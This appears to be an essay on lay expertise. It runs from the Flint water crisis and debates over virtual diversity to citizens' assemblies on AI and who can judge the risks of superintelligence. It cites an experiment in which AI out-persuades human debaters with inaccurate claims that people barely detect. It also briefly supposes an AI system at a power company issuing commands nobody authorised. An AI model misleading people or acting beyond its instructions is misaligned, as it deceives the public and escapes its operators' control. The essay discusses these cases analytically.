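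Edwards's samples came from volunteers, who may have had worse water than their neighbours. But the federal limit applied to samples from the homes most at risk, such as those with lead pipes, and the volunteers had not been able to identify those homes. Results above the limit from a fairly ordinary set of homes were therefore strong evidence of a lead problem.

State officials still dismissed them. Mona Hanna-Attisha, a paediatrician at a Flint hospital, had heard about the missing corrosion treatment from a friend who used to work at the Environmental Protection Agency. She compared young children's blood tests from before and after the change of water, and announced her results on 24 September. In the version she and her colleagues published, the share of children under five with at least 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood rose from 2.4 to 4.9 per cent overall, and from 4.0 to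 10.6 per cent in the neighbourhoods with the most lead in the water. The state disputed her results for a few days, then found the same pattern in its own records. Flint went back to Detroit's water on 16 October.

In 2018, Hernán Gómez and colleagues found that the average blood lead level in young Flint children rose from 1.19 to 1.30 micrograms per deciliter after the change of water. It had been 2.33 in 2006. Some children may have had much higher levels than the average, such as babies fed on formula made with tap water, whom doctors seldom test. But the average increase was smaller than many parents had been led to fear.

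Edwards needed the residents' help to get into hundreds of kitchens, and they needed his to measure the lead and to show that the official instructions concealed it.

### Legionnaires' disease and the falling-out

Besides exposing residents to lead, the change of water probably contributed to an outbreak of Legionnaires' disease, a severe pneumonia that people get by breathing droplets of contaminated water. Between June 2014 and the autumn of 2015, about 90 people in the county caught the disease and 12 of them died. Corroding iron pipes use up the chlorine that would otherwise kill the bacteria, though some researchers attribute many of the cases to one hospital. County health officials suspected the water by early 2015, but the governor did not tell the public about the outbreak until January 2016.

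That month Edwards joined a state committee on Flint's recovery, and over the next two years he reported that lead levels were falling. Residents who still had rashes and no longer believed anything the state told them began to wonder whose side he was on. He also publicly attacked other investigators whom some residents trusted, including a campaign group's investigator who had tested bath water for other chemicals. In May 2018 more than 60 residents signed an open letter complaining about his conduct. He sued three of his critics for defamation, and a judge dismissed the case in 2019. Walters continued to work with him.

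One of the three was Yanna Lambrinidou, with whom Edwards had created a course called "Engineering Ethics and the Public" in 2010. According to *Association between a graduate-level ethics course and engineering students’ priorities, ethical awareness*, the course was a response to worries about a widening gap between engineers and the public they serve. Edwards had therefore thought about this gap for years before he faced it in Flint. He was right that lead levels had fallen, but officials had misled residents for eighteen months, so residents had good reason not to rely on his word alone.

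### Virtual diversity

One remedy for failures like Flint's is to recruit scientists from more varied backgrounds. *Virtual diversity* (Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo, 2024) supports this as a matter of justice but argues that it seldom changes what scientists know. It proposes virtual diversity instead, in which scientists come to understand the experience of outside groups well enough to bring it into scientific debate themselves.

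Their main argument is arithmetical. Suppose that scientists mirrored the population perfectly, and that a share $p$ of the population had some relevant experience. In a core-set of 12 people, the chance that at least one of them had it would be

$1 - (1 - p)^{12}$

| Group | Share of population | Chance of at least one in 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 50% | more than 99.9% |
| Afro-Caribbean people in Britain | 3% | 31% |
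| Residents of Flint in the United States | 0.03% | 0.4% |

The same goes for patients. Collins and colleagues think that more women in gynaecology will improve it, but even a woman doctor has probably never had her patient's rare condition. She learns what it is like mostly by talking to people who have had it.

They allow for exceptions where the missing experience is common to a very large group. Early primatologists, nearly all men, concentrated on aggressive males and assumed their behaviour was natural for all primates. Women entering the field studied other species and paid more attention to females, and the picture changed. By contrast, they argue, James Watson and Francis Crick may have treated Rosalind Franklin unjustly over the structure of DNA, but this did not make the double helix wrong.

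The probability depends on how broadly one defines the relevant experience. Hardly any scientists have lived in Flint, but many more have lived in an old house with lead pipes, or in a town where officials ignored complaints. If one American in twenty has had such an experience, the chance that at least one of 12 specialists has had it rises to 46 per cent. A more varied profession might therefore have helped specialists see the general lesson of Flint, that officials should take brown water seriously, but not what was happening in particular streets.

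Scientists who want to learn from an outside group need interactional expertise, the command of a group's language that Collins acquired among physicists. Collins and colleagues say that the group must have a rich way of talking about the subject and be willing to let a scientist join its social life, and that the scientist needs the time and money for a long stay. One or two people can act as ambassadors for their colleagues. In the Brazilian fishing village of Siribinha, researchers who spent long enough with the fishers learned that the official closed season did not match when the fish spawned there. Changing the timing helped both the fishers and the fish.

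The paper acknowledges that a scientist might claim to speak for people after a few superficial conversations, which it calls "virtual diversity lite". It calls for the profession to take learning about outsiders as seriously as honest reporting of results. But under its scheme scientists also decide which of the outsiders' claims to let in, and most of its critics attacked this.

### Four replies

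*Social Studies of Science* printed four commentaries with the article in 2025. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, used Flint as her main example. She called Edwards exactly the type of translator envisioned in the article, and credited him with getting the water switched back. But she argued that his specialism in lead kept him from appreciating other problems, such as Legionnaires' disease. She thinks scientists who translate for the public regularly underestimate the urgency of its complaints and undervalue its knowledge. She argued that virtual diversity would contain the public, when science ought to involve people throughout an investigation.

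*Virtual diversity revisited* answers that Edwards cannot have been the translator Collins and colleagues had in mind, because a more complete translator would have dealt with all the complaints "one way or another". They say he lacked the understanding of the society as a whole that a good anthropologist acquires. They call Flint a half-full glass, arguing that virtual diversity had solved one part of the problem and shown in principle how to solve the rest.

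It is hard to see what could count against a theory defended this way, since its proponents can blame any failure on incomplete translation. They could answer this objection by saying in advance what a complete translator would do and how many months in Flint it would take.

Parthasarathy's example is also weaker than it looks. Edwards's group did look for the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease. In 2016, Otto Schwake and colleagues at Virginia Tech reported finding little in small buildings in August 2015 and much more in large ones that October. Residents could not have told them about the outbreak, because the officials who knew of it had not announced it. Publishing the number of cases in 2014 would have helped more than a better translator or a place for residents in the laboratory. Her criticism better fits the later dispute, when residents were still complaining of rashes and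 Edwards was reporting on lead.

Brice Laurent's *Can democracy save children's lives?* objected to treating science and politics as separate things, which Laurent called dualism. Collins and colleagues replied much as Collins and Evans had replied to Jasanoff, that two things can be hard to separate and still be different. The Flint case partly supports both sides. The amount of lead in a bottle did not depend on anyone's politics, but the official figure for the city did, because somebody had to decide which bottles counted.

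In *Silence of the labs*, Banu Subramaniam, a feminist scholar of science, argued that people who remember science's part in colonial oppression may not welcome a scientist who arrives offering to learn their ways. The original article had acknowledged that indigenous people in particular might see such a visitor as one more outsider telling them how to live, and that recommending a vaccine is already "a kind of imperialism" in this sense. It accepted this tension for the sake of having scientific medicine. But its conditions for virtual diversity make the difficulty worse, because they require the hosts' goodwill, and the groups that scientists have treated worst are the least likely to offer it.

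Charles Thorpe came closest to the position of Collins and colleagues, who praise how well he understood it. In *Virtual diversity and the value-ladenness of science* he returned to Wynne's Cumbrian farmers, who had built up years of private mistrust before any scientist asked them about sheep. Collins and colleagues regret the overbearing behaviour that caused this mistrust, and think patient engagement could help. But they are uneasy about relying on Wynne, who in their view tends to argue like a lawyer with a client. They note that some ministry scientists stayed on farms for days at a time, and that Wynne describes what the farmers learned from these visits but not what the scientists learned.

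Another disagreement is about emotion. Parthasarathy fears that translation would remove the urgency from what affected people say. The reply is that science has to cool people's commitments before it can test them, with the parents who blamed the MMR vaccine as an example. In Flint, angry residents distributed the test kits around the city in a few weeks, and the results were hard to dismiss because the laboratory was not influenced by that anger. If a translator had toned down the residents before August, there would have been fewer water samples to test.

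### Parthasarathy's proposals for universities

Parthasarathy has since described public distrust as a problem with how scientists innovate and whom they count as experts, rather than a failure to communicate. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Shobita Parthasarathy on how to repair trust in science* (2026) quotes at length from her column in *Science*. She wants American university scientists and engineers to build closer relationships with local people, help them develop their own inventions, and give them credit. She also wants researchers to work with colleagues in the humanities and social sciences to anticipate the harm a technology might do, and to plan with governments and civil society groups for what happens if things go wrong. When a company licenses their work, she thinks they should press their university to make the company keep prices low and continue repairing old devices.

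She takes her models from India, which officially values "grassroots innovations" by people without credentials, and from South Korea. After an outbreak of the respiratory disease MERS, South Korea linked its research on diagnostic tests with patient care and disease surveillance, and could then test for COVID quickly. The Indian policy supports her case for lay inventors, but the Korean one is mainly an example of experts and officials coordinating well, and a government could copy it without consulting patients. In March 2026 she followed the column with an essay in Issues in Science and Technology that again called for society to think differently about expertise (Ford School of Public Policy, 2026).

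Most of these proposals depend on researchers choosing to follow them. So does virtual diversity, although it is proposed as a professional norm. In Flint, state regulators most needed to listen, but they had already heard from Walters, Del Toral and Edwards and rejected what they said.

### The case for interference

*The Epistemic Grounds for Lay Interference in the Conduct of Science* (de Canson, 2025) starts from resistance of this kind. Philosophers often accept that the public should influence which subjects scientists study and how governments use the results. De Canson, a philosopher at Groningen, argues that some lay people should also have power over how scientists do the research, because this will improve the science.

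The argument is about groups whose work she calls extitutional science. Their members are outside the research institutions, have a direct interest in getting an error corrected, and criticise professional research closely by its own standards. They don't mainly try to produce their own findings. They can spot errors because they have learned how the professionals do their research by studying it together, and what the problem is like by pooling many people's experience. One patient's experience would not be enough, because illnesses vary so much.

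Her examples are AIDS and a group of chronic illnesses that includes Long COVID and myalgic encephalomyelitis (ME). Researchers testing treatments for ME have often measured success by asking patients how tired they feel. Patients say this misses the main problem, which is that exertion can bring on a collapse, often after a delay, and sometimes make the illness permanently worse. A patient whose drug lets her do twice as much before she collapses may use the improvement to cook and see friends, feel as tired as before, and be recorded as not having benefited. Patients and researchers therefore developed FUNCAP, a questionnaire about what happens after particular activities. De Canson knew of only one trial for these illnesses that used it, and a charity funded largely by patients and their families and friends was paying for that trial.

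She concludes that inviting lay people to take part is not enough, since whoever invites them can ignore them. She thinks Epstein, and Collins and Evans, give too much credit to the AIDS activists' command of scientific language, and that the protests also mattered because they made the activists who negotiated harder to ignore. To get a similar effect without protests, she proposes that journals and funding bodies use such lay critics as reviewers, so that a bad review could stop a paper or a trial. The *British Medical Journal* already uses patients as reviewers.

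De Canson considers four risks:

- Science deniers might get in. She answers that they do not share scientific standards or engage closely with the research, so they do not qualify.
- Reviewers might not represent their community, as some members of ACT UP complained about their own negotiators. She would exclude anyone who is not part of a group that pools its members' experience.
- They might comment on matters beyond their experience. Editors could give those comments less weight.
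- Their activism might distort the science. She replies that they want an effective treatment, which is what the science is for, and that different reviewers' personal values tend to correct one another.

The first answer is too easy, because some AIDS denialists and campaigners against the MMR vaccine also studied the research closely. To decide whether such a person was engaging with the science or only appeared to be, an editor would need to know roughly who was right. De Canson defines interference as influence that professional scientists do not control, yet she relies on editors, who would usually be professional scientists themselves, to choose the reviewers and throw out incompetent reviews. Her proposal would give patients real influence, but less independence than her argument calls for.

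She also suggests that extitutional science is a sign that the professionals have made errors. This follows only if we have already confirmed that the critics are right. The MMR campaigners were wrong, yet they fit much of her description.

De Canson mentions Flint only in a footnote to her article, as an example of "community science", in which people investigate a local problem for their own use or to put pressure on the authorities. The sampling fits that description, but Walters was doing something closer to extitutional science when she found that the city's reports left out corrosion treatment. De Canson uses "extitutional science" for the work of residents beside a Shell plant in Louisiana, who measured short bursts of air pollution that regulators had assumed were harmless.

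The state never submitted its lead figures to a journal, so lay reviewers at one could not have helped Flint. The nearest equivalent would have been to let residents approve the city's sampling plan before testing began. They might well have asked why the plan left out the houses with the brownest water, but they would probably have needed Edwards or Del Toral to explain what was wrong with running the taps the night before sampling.

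## Citizens' assemblies on artificial intelligence

LeeAnne Walters began investigating Flint's water because it came out of her own taps, whereas the members of a citizens' assembly are chosen by lot. They hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations, and need not know anything about the subject beforehand. In Collins and Evans's terms they belong in the political phase, because they have a stake in the outcome but usually no relevant skill. More than 1,000 assemblies and similar panels have met around the world, according to *New Paper*, an announcement by DemNext, a group that promotes them. A few have dealt with artificial intelligence.

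### From the invitation to the sponsor's reply

A sponsor, usually a government, chooses the subject, writes the question and hires a firm to run the meetings. Belgium's foreign ministry chose AI for a panel in 2024 because it had become "an extremely hot topic".

The organisers then write to thousands of people picked at random. Most don't reply, and those who volunteer tend to be better educated than the rest. The organisers hold a second draw among the volunteers, weighted so that the final group resembles the population in age, sex, education and so on. If half the volunteers have a degree but only a third of the population does, a graduate is half as likely to be chosen as a non-graduate. *Artificial intelligence and democracy* (2025) calls the process quasi-random.

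Weighting can correct for the education of the people who volunteer for an assembly, but not for whatever makes them willing to spend two weekends discussing AI. *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), from the AI Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, describes how few people volunteered for an assembly in French-speaking Switzerland. The organisers wrote to 7,000 people, 734 filled in a questionnaire, and 177 of those, or about one in forty of the people invited, were willing and able to come for all four days. A small group is also an unreliable measure of public opinion. If the public were evenly split on a proposal, 40 people drawn at random would divide 24 to 16, or more unevenly, about a quarter of the time.

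Next, the organisers choose witnesses, who brief the members and answer their questions. In small groups, members discuss what they have heard. They then report back to the full assembly, draft recommendations and vote on them. Organisers often forward only recommendations with more than 75 per cent support, according to *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026).

Once an assembly has made its recommendations, the sponsor's obligations are usually light. In Ireland, a parliamentary committee considers the recommendations and reports to the government. Some governments have to give reasons for rejecting recommendations, but few have to accept any.

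### Belgium and Switzerland

Two panels on AI have left detailed records, a Swiss one that met in November 2025 and a Belgian one that met in early 2024. The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union (2024) gives the organisers' account of the Belgian panel in *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU*.

| | Belgium, 2024 | French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
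| Sponsor | Foreign ministry | EPFL AI Center, with the University of Geneva |
| Members | 60 | 40 |
| Time | Six days over three weekends | Four days over two weekends |
| Question | How AI should develop in Europe, its risks and opportunities, and what to focus on for the next five years | Open, with members choosing the issues |
| Witnesses | More than 40 experts, largely from universities, consultancies and business | Included an EPFL professor, two members of parliament and a speaker from the association CH++ |
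| Result | Nine key messages | 20 proposals |
| Promised follow-up | Officials would pass the messages to politicians | Organisers would publicise the proposals and look for ways to use them |

The Belgian members wanted AI to help workers without replacing them, and suggested that a robot tax might pay for retraining. They also asked for global agreements on AI and for human beings to stay involved in its decisions. They filled in the same questionnaire before and after the panel, scoring each statement from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree):

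| Statement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| I trust artificial intelligence | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| The development of AI worries me | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| AI is a threat to employment | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| AI has many useful applications | 4.9 | 5.0 |

These are large changes for six days, but nobody gave the questionnaire to a similar group who did not take part. The fall in worry about employment is odd, because the members themselves wrote that 7 per cent of jobs may disappear and listed rising unemployment among the risks. Perhaps they had come to think that governments could manage the losses.

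The panel met too late to influence the EU's AI Act, which negotiators had agreed in December 2023. Press Club Brussels reported that the members' worries about deepfakes and AI's environmental impact went further than the Act. According to Belgian FPS Foreign Affairs' *Citizen's panel on AI issues*, when the members presented their conclusions in May 2024, the prime minister told them it was now "up to us to continue the work". Maarten Demarsin, one of the organisers, told Democracy Technologies that the panel was never meant to replace legislators. He hoped it would inform the EU's strategic agenda, which came out that June.

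The Swiss assembly came closer to addressing loss of control of AI. In the questionnaire sent with the invitations, 63 per cent of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable. Slightly fewer were as concerned about job losses. The members included the concern about control in their preamble, under the heading "AI, good servant, bad master". They did not want AI to make decisions in their place and called for limits on its ability to decide things by itself.

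Most of the members' proposals dealt with matters other than keeping AI under control. They asked for a federal office for AI, a tax on companies whose AI causes lasting job losses, a label for work by humans, and a police task force on cybercrime. They also proposed an independent body to audit AI, which might help to keep systems under control, but they wanted it to check ethics and good practice. At the end, 39 members answered another questionnaire and on average reported a more favourable view of AI than before. Marcel Salathé, the EPFL professor who introduced the subject to them, hopes to repeat the exercise nationwide, according to EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master*.

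Other public discussions have recruited people differently. Project Save the World, a group that holds inquiries into global dangers, discussed superintelligence over five weeks from late October 2025. Peace Magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents this as a good example of how citizens' assemblies work, but the participants were members who had signed up. In May 2026, California opened an online consultation on AI to every resident. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) reports that participants most strongly supported holding companies accountable for the harm they cause, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules on safe use. The governor promises that the results will help guide policy, a commitment the Swiss members did not receive. But because any resident could join,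 the results may mainly reflect the views of people who already cared about AI.

### Values, risks and emergencies

A blog post by Xiyue (2026), *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, separates four jobs that people tend to lump together when they propose assemblies on AI:

- Saying what a society values and how much risk it will bear to get it. Assemblies suit this job well, because it calls for slow moral reflection.
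- Diagnosing a technical incident. They suit this badly, because it takes speed and specialist knowledge, and some of the details may be dangerous to share.
- Choosing an emergency response. Officials should do this, but an assembly can help to set limits in advance on what they may do.
- Judging afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. Assemblies suit this too.

If an AI system at a power company started issuing commands that nobody had told it to issue, engineers would have only hours to find out why. The Belgian organisers needed three weekends after recruitment.

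Neither panel tried to diagnose anything, so their record is not evidence of how badly an assembly would do it. The Belgian organisers made much the same division as Xiyue and deliberately left out how AI works, on the grounds that the members' expertise was "social and human, not technological". When the panel voted on its message about the economy, a few members said that they were not well enough informed to say much and that politicians should inform them better.

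Both panels stated their values clearly. The Swiss members, for example, wanted everyone to remain free not to use AI. But neither panel said how much risk it would accept. A regulator cannot work out from "good servant, bad master" how likely a failure has to be before a company must switch a system off. To set a limit, members would probably have needed a concrete choice, such as whether to allow a diagnostic system that saves many patients but occasionally fails in a way that no doctor would. This part of Xiyue's proposal may well be right, but the two panels hardly tested it.

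The members also went well beyond discussing values. The Swiss label for human work would rely on a tamper-proof digital signature, and only specialists can say whether a forger could bypass it. Xiyue's own example of a good assembly, the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, turned an emissions target into concrete policies. People find it hard to discuss what they want without discussing how to get it, so an assembly that recommends policies will need specialists to check that they would work.

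A citizens' jury in Brussels came closest to setting limits for an emergency in advance. *Deliberating the Algorithmic Future* describes the exercise, in which residents discussed whether and how an AI system should distribute electricity during brownouts, when there isn't enough for everyone. They could take their time because no brownout was under way.

Judging officials afterwards is harder than Xiyue suggests, because assembly members would first need a reliable account of what had happened. Michigan's officials gave a false account of Flint's water for well over a year. An assembly that relied on that account would have judged them too leniently.

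Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, want an assembly to help slow the race between AI companies. Landemore is a political theorist at Yale and Tang was Taiwan's first digital minister. They compare the race to a stag hunt, in which the hunters catch the stag only if they all keep their places, but any one of them can leave and catch a hare alone. If a share of the stag is worth three hares, a hunter should stay only when the chance that everyone else stays is at least one in three. With four other hunters who are each 75 per cent likely to stay, independently of one another, that chance is $0.75^4$, or about 32 per cent, so even a hunter who thinks each of the others will probably stay will leave.

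Landemore and Tang conclude that companies and governments need assurance about one another more than they need coercion. Independent evaluators could check what each company is doing, but evaluators engaged by the companies and applying the companies' own risk thresholds will not reassure a rival. Landemore and Tang therefore want an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of the companies and national governments. Their proposal would fit Xiyue's division if the evaluators did the diagnosis and the assembly said how much risk was acceptable. But the US and Chinese governments would both have to believe that the organisers had chosen the question and the witnesses fairly, and observers disagree about whether even the Belgian organisers did so.

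### Who chooses the question and the speakers

Wynne's complaint that institutions decide what an issue is about before consulting anyone also applies to citizens' assemblies. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) identifies dependence on sponsors as their major weakness and observes that members tend to work on the question they are given almost as if it were a problem in mathematics.

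Petit and Oleart, two researchers in Brussels, attended all three weekends of the Belgian panel. In *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (2026), they accuse its organisers of using citizens to make existing policy look democratic. The organisers asked how AI should develop, which left no obvious place to ask whether it should be developed at all. Their list of suggested books and films included one book by the president of Microsoft and another by the head of its AI division. They invited no critical experts from trade unions or digital rights groups. A moderator cut off a member who asked why the war in Ukraine had come up so often in a session on defence when Israel's use of AI had not come up at all.

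Petit and Oleart's most damaging claim is that the organisers thought the members had become too critical of AI in the early sessions and changed the speakers for the last weekend to "re-balance" this. The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union says instead that the citizens set the direction and the speakers responded to them. If Petit and Oleart are right, the rise in trust from 2.6 to 3.8 is partly a result of the organisers' choice of speakers.

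Petit and Oleart go too far when they say that calls for private investment and low taxes dominated the economic part of the results. The members also suggested a robot tax and warned that monopolies in AI could endanger democracy, so they were not simply repeating what a technology company would like to hear. (Petit and Oleart could follow only the French-speaking groups, though much of the work took place in full sessions with interpreters.) The members were free to criticise the industry, but the organisers did not ask them whether Europe should build less AI.

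The Swiss design gave members more control. On the second day they proposed and voted on their own issues, which left eight groups. On the third day they merged some of these, dropped one as a separate theme and kept five. The procedure left them free to discuss whether some kinds of AI should exist.

But the members chose their issues after Salathé had told them what AI is and what resources it needs. The EPFL AI Center employed him, organised the assembly and paid for part of it, and one of the final proposals was for lasting funding for AI research, with EPFL named among the possible recipients. This doesn't show that he steered them. People in the earlier survey already trusted universities more than any other institution to develop AI responsibly. The members gave EPFL 9.8 out of 11 for neutrality, but people new to a subject can't easily notice what a speaker has left out. Organisers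 could reduce the problem by letting members call their own witnesses and by asking them after the first day whether the assembly had the right question.

### AI as a witness and as a note-taker

Some organisers now use AI to run panels as well as holding panels about it. The Brussels jury used generative AI tools in its discussions, while the Swiss members chose to deliberate without them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in June, gives organisers a reason to be careful. It reports four experiments in which 6,923 people had nearly 19,000 conversations.

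In one experiment, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages about it with either a person or an AI system for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted about something non-political. Ordinary people moved opinion by 4.7 points more than the neutral chat did. Debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition moved it by 8.3 points. AI moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

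AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the debaters, who had by then received extra coaching. AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation under these limits, compared with about 37 without them. People could hardly tell which claims were false. Whether they felt their partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate.

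Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But assembly members vote within days or weeks of hearing the evidence, when most of the effect may still remain.

An AI system that briefs members therefore acts as a witness, and an unusually persuasive one. Hackenburg and colleagues told their systems to persuade, and a system told to explain both sides might change opinions much less. But the organisers write those instructions, and members cannot easily tell whether the answers favour one side. The experiments suggest precautions such as limiting the AI to short answers, publishing its instructions, and having specialists check its claims before members vote. The effect on a real panel could also be smaller because members talk to one another and question human witnesses, which people in the experiments did not do.

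Summarising carries a different risk, which is leaving things out. The Belgian organisers recorded some of the discussions and had OpenAI's GPT-4 summarise transcripts of about 15 pages. A laptop in the middle of the table often recorded too badly to use, but individual microphones worked well. Petit and Oleart call the transcription test unsuccessful, which is true of the laptop recordings. The summaries largely matched the facilitators' notes but left out a few details. The match is encouraging, but a missing detail could be an objection that only one member raised.

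The simplest safeguard is to have people check the AI's summary of their views. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* reports that Team Mirai, a Japanese political party, uses AI to summarise what citizens tell it, but receives each summary only after the citizen has confirmed it. Sixty assembly members can check a summary of their own discussion in an afternoon, but checking a summary of millions of answers is much harder. Yet Carnegie Endowment (2026) presents AI's main attraction as the possibility that it could extend deliberation beyond groups of tens or hundreds.

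In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore proposes that AI companies use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what the technology should do and never do. Online discussions between people would follow, then national assemblies and a global one, which could change or replace the first results, though she thinks there may not be time for this. She admits that the models doing the summarising are not neutral, and cites a comparison by *The Economist* of 25 models with surveys from 88 countries. The models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's, and tended to flatten the differences between cultures.

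Relying on the companies is also a problem because, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out, whoever builds a persuasive system can tilt a dispute by choosing which positions it argues for. Under Landemore's plan, companies would ask the public what the companies should be allowed to build. If time ran out, the only result would be a summary of the answers produced by the companies' models.

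## Which questions about superintelligence lay people can judge

Several leading AI companies want to build superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning think tank, published a Statement on Superintelligence that called for a ban on developing it. The ban would last until there was both broad scientific agreement that developers would build it "safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists signatories as different as the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the broadcaster Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. The statement had 32,214 signatories when the blogger thezvi wrote about it in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

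The Statement's two conditions look like Collins and Evans's technical and political phases. Specialists would judge whether anyone can build superintelligence safely, and the public would judge whether it should be built at all. But the Statement gives each group a veto. Collins and Evans would let a government overrule a scientific consensus as long as it admitted doing so, whereas under the Statement no government could permit superintelligence until scientists agreed it could be built safely.

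The institute also commissioned a poll of Americans, in which 64 per cent thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5 per cent supported the present unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, summarised this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which doesn't follow, because someone can want regulation and still want their own country to build it first. The 64 per cent figure is better evidence of what people want. Those respondents made a lay judgement about when development should be allowed, and left scientists to judge whether superintelligence is safe and controllable.

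Dean Ball, who now works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, objected to the conditions. He told other commentators that he would have kept quiet if the Statement had said "we shouldn't do this ever". But he couldn't see how research could proceed under a ban that lasted until somebody proved superintelligence safe. Tegmark replied that people rightly called for an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that limits on child labour are far easier to put into practice. The problem he raised is real, because researchers may have to build something close to a superintelligence to learn whether they can control one. The Statement also doesn't specify who decides when a consensus exists.

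### Whose consensus?

Collins and Evans define a core-set by its members' experience. A core-set for superintelligence may be possible even though nobody has experience of such a system. Physicists spent decades building gravitational-wave detectors and arguing about what they would record before first detecting a wave in 2015. People who train AI models, test them and try to break their safeguards have comparable experience of weaker systems.

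However, specialists disagree about how much the weaker systems reveal. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about later ones. (An aligned model pursues the aims its developers intended.) *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) gives the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence and expects human extinction if researchers build it with anything like present methods.

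The people who build and test present models are the natural core-set if lessons from those models carry over to superintelligence. Otherwise, a theorist who has never trained a large model may have as good a claim to belong to it. Anyone choosing the experts would therefore have to settle part of the dispute about control first.

The choice affects the answer. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, also from MIRI, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues quote several estimates of the danger. Bensinger and colleagues add Hinton's estimate.

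| Who is counted | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Researchers at top AI conferences, 2023 | 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task |
| Yoshua Bengio, 2023 | 20% chance of catastrophe |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Over 50% in April 2024, though he has also called 10% within 20 years a reasonable figure to give governments |
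| MIRI's researchers | Extinction is the expected outcome with present methods |

These people were not all estimating the same event, so the figures are only roughly comparable. But a minister who asked the conference researchers would find that most put the danger below 10 per cent, while one who asked MIRI would find agreement on extinction. Scher and colleagues write of a "broad consensus in the field" that misaligned AI poses a significant threat of catastrophe. They may be right, since a 5 per cent chance of extinction would be a significant threat, but the researchers who agree that the danger exists still disagree about its size.

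For now, the Statement avoids most of this difficulty by requiring a consensus on safety. Even conference researchers are far from agreeing that superintelligence would be safe, since 38 per cent of them see at least a one-in-ten chance of disaster.

The choice of experts would matter much more once a company claimed to have solved the problem. Suppose that 360 of its 400 researchers say the new system is safe, and 40 of 100 outside specialists agree. Then 80 per cent of all 500 specialists think the system is safe, which many people would call a consensus, but only 40 per cent of the outsiders do. The company's researchers would know the system best, but some people who thought the work too dangerous would have left or never joined. The outsiders would be biased too, because people who see no danger in AI seldom spend their careers studying its dangers.

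### Who has judged AI well so far

Lay people might use track records to choose between experts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

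| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
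| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Judging the forecasters by their interests would have been a mistake here. Company leaders had products to sell and investors to impress, which is usually a good reason to discount what people say, but their forecasts were among the most accurate. Their interests are also a poor guide to whether their warnings are believable. VandeHei and Allen (September 2026) reported such warnings in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, a few days after OpenAI's leaders had called the pace of AI frightening. People who warn against their own product seem more believable because they have something to lose, but their warnings may also make the product sound valuable.

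Todd's comparison is weaker evidence than the number of forecasts suggests. Most results depended on whether AI would keep improving at the faster rate that began in 2024. It did, so anyone who had expected a slowdown was wrong on nearly every question. If progress had slowed, the company leaders would probably have come last. Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or the size of the economy.

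The bigger limitation is that these people were predicting what AI would be able to do, and skill at that may not help predict whether a system will stay under control. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on standard questions, but that researchers still need to learn how well these systems handle conditional ones. Whether a superintelligence, if built, would obey its makers is a conditional question, and it might be too late to use the result by the time anyone could score the answers.

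### Checking a company's account of itself

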